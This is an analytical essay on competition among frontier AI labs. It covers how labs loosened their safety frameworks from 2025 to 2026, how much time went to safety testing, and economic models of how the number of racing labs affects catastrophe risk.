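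Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Neither xAI nor any Chinese lab had joined by the end of that year, and members did not agree to wait for one another.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made commitments on safety. Sixteen signed at first, among them xAI and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own limits. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. By then twenty companies had signed and about a dozen had published a framework. Zhipu and the French company Mistral had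 not. Because each company set its own limits, a lab that wanted to go faster could choose looser ones.

### The race to the top

If labs won't accept a common rule, one of them might still improve the others by example. Amodei says he founded Anthropic on this theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. In his November 2026 essay, he describes three ways a careful company can change its rivals. They can copy the safety techniques it publishes. They may have to match its practices to attract staff, and customers and journalists can sometimes create the same pressure. Its published analyses of risk also help the public and governments oversee all the labs.

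Amodei concedes that although being ahead gives a company more influence, it also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. His examples, which *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October, include holding back a model called Mythos for four months and turning away firms controlled from China.

His critics think the downside now dominates. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself says could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more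 than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, warning of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". His account also warrants some caution, because he has advised xAI.

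In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in 2024 and left about three months before the statement, explains how this might happen to people who mean well. If they believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and so does almost any compromise that keeps it there. He says this reasoning led Anthropic from being unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, to planning to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually to seeing pushing forward as desirable. Jacob Coxon, another former employee, made a similar charge in September, saying that Anthropic's people "believe no one else will act responsibly", according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

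This reasoning brought OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI into the field, and it is now used to justify staying in front. Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he isn't sure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

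Both sides can be partly right, because a company can improve its rivals' practices while also making them hurry. Amodei's claim is about how much worse things would be without Anthropic, which nobody can observe, but one can check whether particular practices spread.

Safety frameworks are his best example. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and then came the dozen or so published before the Paris summit. Anthropic can't take all the credit, since an outside evaluator, now called METR, had promoted the idea and governments had asked for frameworks at the Seoul summit. The frameworks also demanded little of labs while no model was near the limits they set. Labs began to loosen them as models got closer, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

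Other labs did not copy Anthropic's decision to hold back a product. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) recounts that the company's founders had a version of their chatbot Claude in 2022 and kept it from the public because they feared starting a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and started one anyway. This is a weaker test of Amodei's theory than it looks, because few people outside the company knew about the delay at the time, and recruits and customers can't reward restraint they haven't heard of.

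Employees can't easily reward a lab for the right amount of safety work either. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on controlling very capable AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, later called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". So staff concern for safety was enough to get a promise from a rival lab, as Amodei would predict, but it didn't get the team the promised compute. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1% and 2%, and OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

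As a remedy, Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside the labs, as regulators do with banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have influence only because governments require them and can impose fines. He expects evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill to end up more like Enron's accountants.

The labs moved together in the opposite direction on military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Between 2024 and 2026 all four gradually reversed course and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. Competition may not be the whole explanation, since some of their leaders would say they changed their minds about whether such work is wrong. But a lab that bans military uses gives up contracts that a rival can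 take, and none of these bans lasted or stopped other labs from seeking defence work.

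## How competition entered the labs' safety rules, 2025 to mid-2026

A safety framework restrains a lab only if the lab follows it even when its rivals are less careful. In 2025 and early 2026, several labs put in writing that they might not follow their frameworks in that situation. OpenAI and Google made some of their safeguards depend on other labs' behaviour, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other labs did not.

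### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Before 2025, OpenAI's rule was to release no model it rated above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025, the company replaced its risk scale with two levels of capability. A "High" model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier and needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could create new ways of causing such harm and needs safeguards during development too.

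The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also contains a clause on marginal risk, the risk a lab adds to what others have already created. If another frontier lab releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own for that type of danger. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. It must first "rigorously confirm" what has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other lab.

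Under a less noticed provision with fewer conditions, OpenAI's safety advisers consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. They don't have to announce how much this influenced them, so a careless rival could affect a release without outsiders knowing.

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, nine months after the first version. It added that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Google's reason was that some protections do society little good unless every lab has them. It set no test for when this would apply and did not promise to announce when it did.

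Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, sets a threshold that depends on what rivals have released. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. Once another company has released a model that can do the same damage, Meta's is no longer unique, so the threshold can move even if the framework's text stays the same. xAI's framework of August 2025 relies more on fixed numbers. For example, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in xAI's tests, a limit that xAI can change but that doesn't depend on what rivals do.

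The strength of the marginal-risk argument depends on the danger. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon will use the least protected model that is good enough, so one lab's filters achieve little if an equally capable model has none. The same goes for theft, because a spy can steal from the lab with the weakest security. But if a lab might lose control of its own AI, a rival's carelessness doesn't make the lab's precautions less useful, because each uncontrolled system is an extra danger.

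### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required Anthropic to withdraw a model or delete its weights if the company couldn't provide the safeguards the model required, or an adequate temporary substitute. Anthropic would also have to pause training on any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

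This promise always had an exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

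On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections in the first group and put stronger ones, such as security against hackers working for well-resourced states, in the second. It wrote of the stronger ones that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If one lab paused while others went ahead, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

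In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and noted that, according to the research organisation RAND, the highest security standard Anthropic had considered was "currently not possible" for any company.

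Williams and Freund point out that the change reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if its rivals were careless. It now promises weaker ones and will raise them in three situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (one that could fit two years of AI progress into one), and clearly no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
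- Every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their safety, and delay if it has to.
- One competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two situations become less likely as more labs compete, because a single competitor can rule out either one. Even if Anthropic has a clear lead, delaying shrinks the lead that justified the delay, so a lab six months ahead has promised to wait less than six months.

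Anthropic can still pause by choice. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because rivals' models are already dangerous, it must publish a comparison with those models and get approval from its board and the trust that oversees the company.

The timing of the February change looks suspicious. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. It had already published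 a report on those risks for Opus 4.6 and went on to require regular risk reports, so the change reduced Anthropic's obligations more than it reduced the information available to the public.

### How one exception can set off another

In a hypothetical case, three labs have safeguards that all rate 8 on a ten-point scale, and a fourth lab releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that rate only 3.

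1. Lab A has a clause like OpenAI's. It confirms the facts, announces a change and lowers its safeguards to 5, which is still above 3.
2. Lab B has a clause like Anthropic's old footnote. It might have ignored a single careless newcomer, but now a major competitor also has weaker safeguards than its own. It moves to 5.
3. Lab C has a clause like Google's. Most of the field no longer follows protocols like its own, so it moves to 5 as well.
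4. Lab A looks again. The fourth lab is still at 3, so Lab A can go down to 4, and the others can follow.

Each lab can argue that its own change makes little difference. Suppose the fourth lab's release has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, and each of the other three labs adds one percentage point by moving from 8 to 5. A lab that regards one point as negligible would approve its own move, but the three moves together raise the risk to 13%.

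OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the offender means its safeguards can fall only to just above the weakest lab's. This is milder than Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the runner-up wins by undercutting the leader on safety. But the weakest lab still sets the limit, and a new lab can lower that limit but never raise it. If each lab's safeguards were equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 10, the weakest of two labs would average 3.3 and the weakest of five would average 1.7.

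No lab is known to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. OpenAI would have to announce it, but Google and Meta could use theirs without saying so. A lab can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did, which avoids the conditions attached to an exception. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and explain any major change to it, but lets them decide how strict the framework is.

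OpenAI's next steps don't fit well with Williams and Freund's worry that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its framework after a security breach and signs that its next model, Astra, was nearing the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimated that the company's new monitoring takes about 20% extra compute. In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and required stronger safeguards for it, according to its *Path to Astra*.

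### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some safety testers less than a week with o3, a model due out that month. Testers had been given six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed the shorter tests on pressure to keep up with competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into the work, so a test lasting a few days might have missed them.

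OpenAI has another explanation for shorter testing. It can now improve models often, sometimes without a major new training run. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes automated tests that can keep up with this "faster cadence", alongside slower investigations by experts. A shorter test may be just as thorough if a program can do in an afternoon what took a team a month. A small upgrade to a model that testers already know also needs less work than GPT-4 did. The number of days spent on testing therefore can't show on its own whether testing got worse.

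Better evidence comes from cases where a lab set the release date first and fitted the testing around it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. The company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. Automation doesn't explain why staff felt rushed. The launch came a day before Google's annual developer conference, though the reports don't prove that OpenAI chose the date for that reason.

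In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI like Google's in 2022. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for the release date. The episode is good evidence that a rival can make a lab hurry, but weaker evidence about safety, because the employees reportedly wanted time to make the model better, not necessarily safer.

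### Late reports and mixed grades

Labs usually release a new model with a system card or model card that describes its abilities and safety test results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later, arguing that the release was experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later.

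These delays fit the idea that labs cut corners to catch up, since xAI was one of the newest labs. But Anthropic faced the same competitors and published a long system card for Claude Opus 4 the day it released the model in May 2025. Competition evidently doesn't force a lab to publish late, and a company's priorities may matter more. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, which should make such delays rarer.

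Two outside ratings of AI companies moved in opposite directions. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the Future of Life Institute raised Anthropic from C to C+, Google DeepMind from D+ to C and OpenAI from D+ to C+. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Both ratings changed their criteria and the companies they covered, so their scores are not fully comparable from year to year. They also measure different things, and a lab could write better safety plans while disclosing less of the information about its data and computing that rivals could use.

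### The gaps between releases

If competition makes labs hurry, new models should come out more often. This table shows the number of calendar months between each lab's main releases up to April 2026.

| Lab | Releases counted | Gaps in months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o, o1-preview, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 14, 4, 7, 4, 4, 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023), Claude 3, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 8, 3, 8, 3, 6, 3 |
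| Google | Gemini 1.0 (December 2023), 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 2, 10, 3, 8, 3 |
| xAI | Grok-1 (November 2023), Grok-2, Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 9, 6, 5, 4 |
| Meta | Llama 2 (July 2023), Llama 3, Llama 4, Muse Spark (April 2026) | 9, 12, 12 |

Only xAI's gaps between model releases shrank every time. OpenAI's shortened a great deal after GPT-4 but less clearly after that, while Anthropic and Google alternated between long and short gaps. Meta faced the same competition but took longer, partly because Llama 4 disappointed and the company rebuilt its AI group. The gaps also depend on which models are counted. Including GPT-5.1, for instance, would split one of OpenAI's four-month gaps into a three-month gap and a one-month gap.

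More frequent releases may also reflect a change in how labs schedule them. A lab that once saved up a year of improvements for one large release can now publish them in four smaller steps without doing research any faster. Smaller steps could be safer, since each brings fewer surprises. But they give testers more deadlines and put more pressure on labs not to delay. If rivals release something every three months, a lab that delays by two months may release a model that is already out of date.

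### The defence and its critics

The labs' defence is that a company that promised to stop alone would lose the lead to a less careful developer. Semafor quoted an Anthropic executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

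Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the labs closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund add that an actual pause would have shown the public and governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report admitting the risks are too high would not have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

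Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could badly hurt the company.

But a promise can be useful even if rivals doubt it. In the assurance game, a lab should pace if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pace. A promise that raises this estimate from 45% to 55% therefore changes the lab's best choice, even though the lab still sees a 45% chance that its rival will break its word. Anthropic withdrew its promise before any rival had forced it to, which gave the other labs a reason to think it less likely to pace.

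## Economic models of 2026: what an extra lab does

The labs that loosened their safety rules blamed competition, but that doesn't show whether five rivals are worse than one. Three economic models dated between December 2025 and November 2026 address this question, and their results conflict.

### Splitting one pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build AGI. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first. Safety work makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but slows the firm down. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one caused it.

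Suppose an industry has 12 units of chips, staff and money. Three firms would have 4 units each, and six would have 2 each. The model implies that the six firms together would put more of the 12 units into speed than the three would. Because the total is fixed, this leaves less for safety, so AGI would arrive sooner and be more dangerous. In Loury's patent race, by contrast, each new firm brought its own money and could spend it only on speed.

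The frontier labs are somewhere in between. xAI and the Chinese labs brought new money into the industry when they started. But advanced chips and experienced researchers are scarce, and a new lab gets many of them by outbidding the others. The result therefore applies better to chips and researchers than to money.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though each can expect to lose by reaching AGI.

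In an invented example, the first firm to build a safe AGI gains 100, and every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe. With three firms, competition pushes the risk of catastrophe to 30%, so reaching AGI is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. With four firms, the risk is 40%, and reaching AGI is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. The critical number of firms is therefore between three and four.

A firm would rather nothing happened than join a race worth −20 to it. But if a rival is about to build AGI anyway, staying out is worth −80, because the firm faces the same 40% risk with no chance of the prize. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A rule that stopped all four firms would leave each at 0, which is better than either alternative. That could explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions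 on the race. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita makes this point and adds that calls for regulation need not be purely public-spirited.

In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability research, but more dangerous when the number is above it.

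The reversal probably happens because extra resources also make rivals faster. With four firms, each would like AGI to stay unbuilt for as long as possible, since that is worth 0 and winning is worth −20. If its rivals get more chips, the wait will probably be shorter, and a firm that doesn't win is more likely to get −80 than 0. Winning becomes more urgent, so the firm spends the extra money on speed and may move some of its safety budget there too. With three firms, winning is worth having even if no rival is close, and a firm with more to spend has a reason to protect what it hopes to win.

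Government restrictions on chips could therefore make the race safer when many labs are competing but more dangerous when few are. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors, for example through mergers, and then supporting those that remain.

In some versions of the model, adding a public project that puts safety ahead of speed improves the outcome, partly because private firms respond by becoming more careful. The claim that an extra developer makes things worse therefore holds for entrants that want to win, but a sixth lab with different aims could have the opposite effect.

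The firms in this model choose once and cannot react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes it as a version of Armstrong and colleagues' static race with market structure added. Real labs do react, which might make restraint easier than the model implies.

### Two racers may be enough

In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, players race at a negative expected value even when there are only two of them. Each decides when to deploy AGI. Deploying costs *I*, and the AGI is worth *A* if it is safe, which has probability *π*. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*. The player who deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. The two payoffs are

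- first: (1 − *S*)*πA* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- second: *SπA* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a player goes first or second. Going first is therefore better whenever *A* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each player 100, and the second player gets nothing. Each player will deploy once AGI is worth 20, although the expected gain doesn't cover the risk until AGI is worth 120. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". If a catastrophe cost 1,000 instead of 100, the top of the range would rise to 1,020 and the bottom would stay at 20.

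Tan expects the same cancellation with more than two players, since each player suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it. If that is right, two labs would already race regardless of the danger, and cutting the field from six labs to two would not help much. This supports the claim that the race will persist but undermines the claim that more labs make it worse.

The weak point is that Tan compares only going first with going second, though both players could also wait. If AGI is worth 100 in the example, going first is worth −10, going second is worth −50 and waiting together is worth 0. Two players who trusted each other would wait, as in the assurance game. Tan rules this out by assuming that the race is under way and that each player expects the other to accelerate. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before a race begins, and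 a large enough danger makes restraint stable. So the disagreement is largely about whether the labs can still choose to wait. Tan accepts that a leader could wait if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from deploying, but he thinks a rival that learned the leader was close might rush to deploy something unsafe.

Players have more reason to race when they trust themselves more than their rivals. A player who thinks its own AGI would be 60% likely to be safe, and its rival's only 50%, gains an extra incentive to go first equal to 10% of *D*, the size of the catastrophe. This "saviour premium" grows with *D*, so the player most worried about catastrophe may hurry the most. This fairly describes why OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI entered the field.

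Tan's remedies would have to be large. In the example, a catastrophe would cost the two players a total of 200, so together they would want to wait until AGI was worth 220. To make each player wait that long, the second one would have to get about 45% of the gains. Alternatively, the first player could post a deposit of 200 and lose it if it deployed without a safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat.

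### The price of a month

Gan asks how much safety a lab would have to gain before it agreed to slow down by another month. His model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses one share of its compute to use for capability research for the whole period. A smaller share delays the lab's arrival at that endpoint, which gives safety research more time to make each step less dangerous.

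Gan measures danger as hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not happened yet. Adding up the months gives cumulative hazard. A hazard of 1% a month for a year makes 0.12, which corresponds to about an 11% probability of catastrophe. The other quantities are:

- *N*, the number of labs
- *r*, the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values a payoff that comes a month later
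- *B*, what every lab is worth at the end if there has been no catastrophe
- Π, the prize, which goes to one lab on top of *B*
- κ, how much the prize depends on speed, so that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ
- *V*, the reduction in the industry's cumulative hazard if every lab took a month longer

Suppose that all the labs are level and one of them considers delaying by a month.

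1. Gan's main version assumes that each lab causes 1/*N* of the industry's hazard. One lab's delay therefore cuts cumulative hazard by *V*/*N*, which raises its expected payoff by about the same proportion.
2. Its payoff comes a month later, which costs it *r*.
3. Its chance of winning falls from 1/*N* by about κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying that by Π gives the loss in expected prize money. The lab's whole stake is Π/*N* + *B*, so the loss as a proportion of the stake is κ(*N* − 1)Π/(*N*(Π + *NB*)).

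The lab accepts the delay if the benefit in the first step is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying everything by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*).

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. The hurdle is much lower for a rule that delays every lab by one month. Such a rule cuts hazard by the full *V* and leaves each lab's odds of winning unchanged. The only loss is *r*, so the rule is worthwhile whenever *V* ≥ *r*.

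Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and Π at 3*B*. With this κ, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. The hurdle for three labs then has three parts:

- discounting, *r*: 0.25%
- the hazard externality, (*N* − 1)*r*: 0.50%
- the contest for the prize, κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*): 7.5%

They add up to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The externality is an extra 0.50% because a lab bears the whole cost of its own delay but counts only a third of the hazard that an industry-wide delay would avoid. If waiting has to avoid 0.083 of cumulative hazard across all three labs, one lab's share is about 0.028.

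### From two labs to five

In Gan's main case, the faster labs go, the more hazard they avoid by waiting another month. They therefore speed up until *V* reaches the hurdle, so a higher hurdle means faster research. The table shows this for two to five labs. No lab can use more than 95% of its compute to go faster, because Gan reserves 5% for safety.

| Labs | Hurdle, % a month | Part from the contest | Research share | Takeoff period, months | Chance of catastrophe |
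|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are scenario inputs that Gan assumed, not findings. Gan also assumed that three racing labs put half their compute into research, and then chose κ so that the model would reproduce that share. The model shows how far the figures move when something else changes, such as the number of labs.

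On these assumptions, adding a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe the most, by 22 percentage points. A fourth adds 6 points and a fifth adds none, because four labs are already going as fast as they can. The hurdle still rises with each extra lab, but by less each time.

The advantage of a head start matters about as much as the number of labs. If a head start improved the odds only half as much, three labs would put 8% of their compute into research and face a 49% risk, slightly less than two labs face in the main case. A regulator might therefore do as much good by making it easier for customers to switch to a later model as by removing a competitor.

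The common rule in the table is extreme, because at 0.06% labs would almost stop capability research and rely on growing supplies of compute for progress. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the best share would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. A lab that slowed to 0.06% alone would reduce the risk by only about a quarter as much as the common rule would.

Gan also removed each cause of racing separately. If speed did not affect who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, a drop of 63 points, compared with 69 under the common rule. If each lab instead counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. The two reductions overlap because each cause strengthens the other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates will take three times as much risk for the same improvement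 in its odds of winning. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the 69-point drop.

### If each lab brings its own danger

Gan's main version holds the industry's total hazard constant for a given research share, so a fourth lab makes the other three less dangerous. He does this to isolate how an extra lab changes incentives, and doesn't suggest that it describes the physical risk. In a second version, every lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, equal to a third of the total for three labs. The condition becomes

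*V* ≥ 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)Π/(Π + *NB*).

The hurdle is now 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. It peaks at three because an extra lab has two opposing effects. Each lab gains another rival to take the prize from, but its expected winnings fall relative to *B*, which every lab keeps if nothing goes wrong. With many labs, each would be risking a certain *B* for a small chance of Π. In the main version, each lab also counts a smaller fraction of the hazard as the number of labs grows, which hides the second effect.

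In the cases Gan calculated, the total risk still rises with every lab from one to five, though he has not proved that it always does. With five labs, the hurdle is the same as with two, so each lab does as much research as it would with a single rival. But five labs are creating hazard instead of two, so the total is two and a half times as large. The fifth lab makes the others slightly less hurried, but it adds more hazard than this removes.

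The peak comes at *N* = 1 + √(1 + Π/*B*) labs, so it rises with the prize, Π. It is three labs when Π is 3*B* and five when Π is 15*B*. A fifth lab should therefore make the others hurry if the winner of the AI race will take nearly everything, but if several labs will do well, the bigger worry is how many separate systems could go wrong.

Neither version is obviously right about the physical risk. The second is closer if the main danger is that a lab loses control of its own AI. Fudenberg and Koh instead model risk as coming only from the most advanced firm's capability. An extra lab would then add danger only by pushing the frontier forward or by making the leader do so.

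### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, labs would stop racing if each of them published all its capability findings immediately. A lab that did more research would speed up its rivals exactly as much as itself, so it could not improve its odds of winning.

The hazard externality would disappear too. Suppose one of three labs increases its research share by 3 points, which raises the average by 1 point. The extra point of common research brings the lab's arrival forward, and the lab faces all of the extra hazard because there is only one frontier. It weighs the same benefit against the same hazard as someone setting an industry-wide rule would, so its hurdle falls from 8.3% to 0.25%. The average research share falls to 0.06%, compared with 0.33% if the labs kept their findings private but no longer competed for the prize.

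Part of the result comes from how Gan models pooling. He treats the labs' combined research as the average of what they do, so three labs that share everything advance no faster than one lab working alone. In practice, sharing would let them avoid repeating each other's work and combine ideas. The same effort might then take them further, even if they wanted to slow down.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of his ideal:

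- They come late. With his value of κ, a lab that publishes six months after a discovery has had a head start that multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.6.
- Labs keep some research private, which gives them something to race on. Even a lab that publishes a model's trained parameters need not explain how it made them.
- Foreign rivals can use the findings as well, and the model leaves them out.

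The model also counts only loss of control over AI as catastrophe, and leaves out harm from people who misuse published methods. So the result explains what drives the race better than it supports publishing everything. It also doesn't apply to rules that make labs disclose how much compute they use for safety, since labs would still keep their discoveries secret under those rules.

### Where the numbers stop working

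Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals described as tentative in its subtitle. In the same example, the risk would fall to 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would also lower the risk to 40%, and used that assumption to set how quickly safety research reduces risk.

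He treats 75% as the top of a range and repeats the exercise with 25%, the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 that the Samotsvety group of forecasters gave in 2022. Racing labs still go much faster than a common rule would allow, but there is less to gain from stopping them. The rule cuts the risk by 21 points, from 25% to 3.8%, and the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. In the 75% case, the cut was 69 points and the racing hurdle was 33 times the common rule's.

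The contest also matters less in the low-risk case. On average it accounts for 44% of the smaller gap, and the hazard externality accounts for more than half. Making labs bear the danger they create is therefore at least as important in this case as weakening the prize. In the high-risk case, weakening the prize closes most of the gap if it is done first.

Outside certain ranges, no value of κ makes three labs settle on a 50% research share:

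- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. The danger is then so small that discounting and the externality push labs past 50% even without a prize.
- The takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is packed into less time, so each month spent waiting is itself riskier.
- The risk after a year's pause is above about 49%, which means that safety research achieves too little to reward a delay.
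- More than about 79% of the hazard comes from having capable models in use, and less than 21% from training new ones. Slowing down then leaves the labs exposed to dangerous models for longer.

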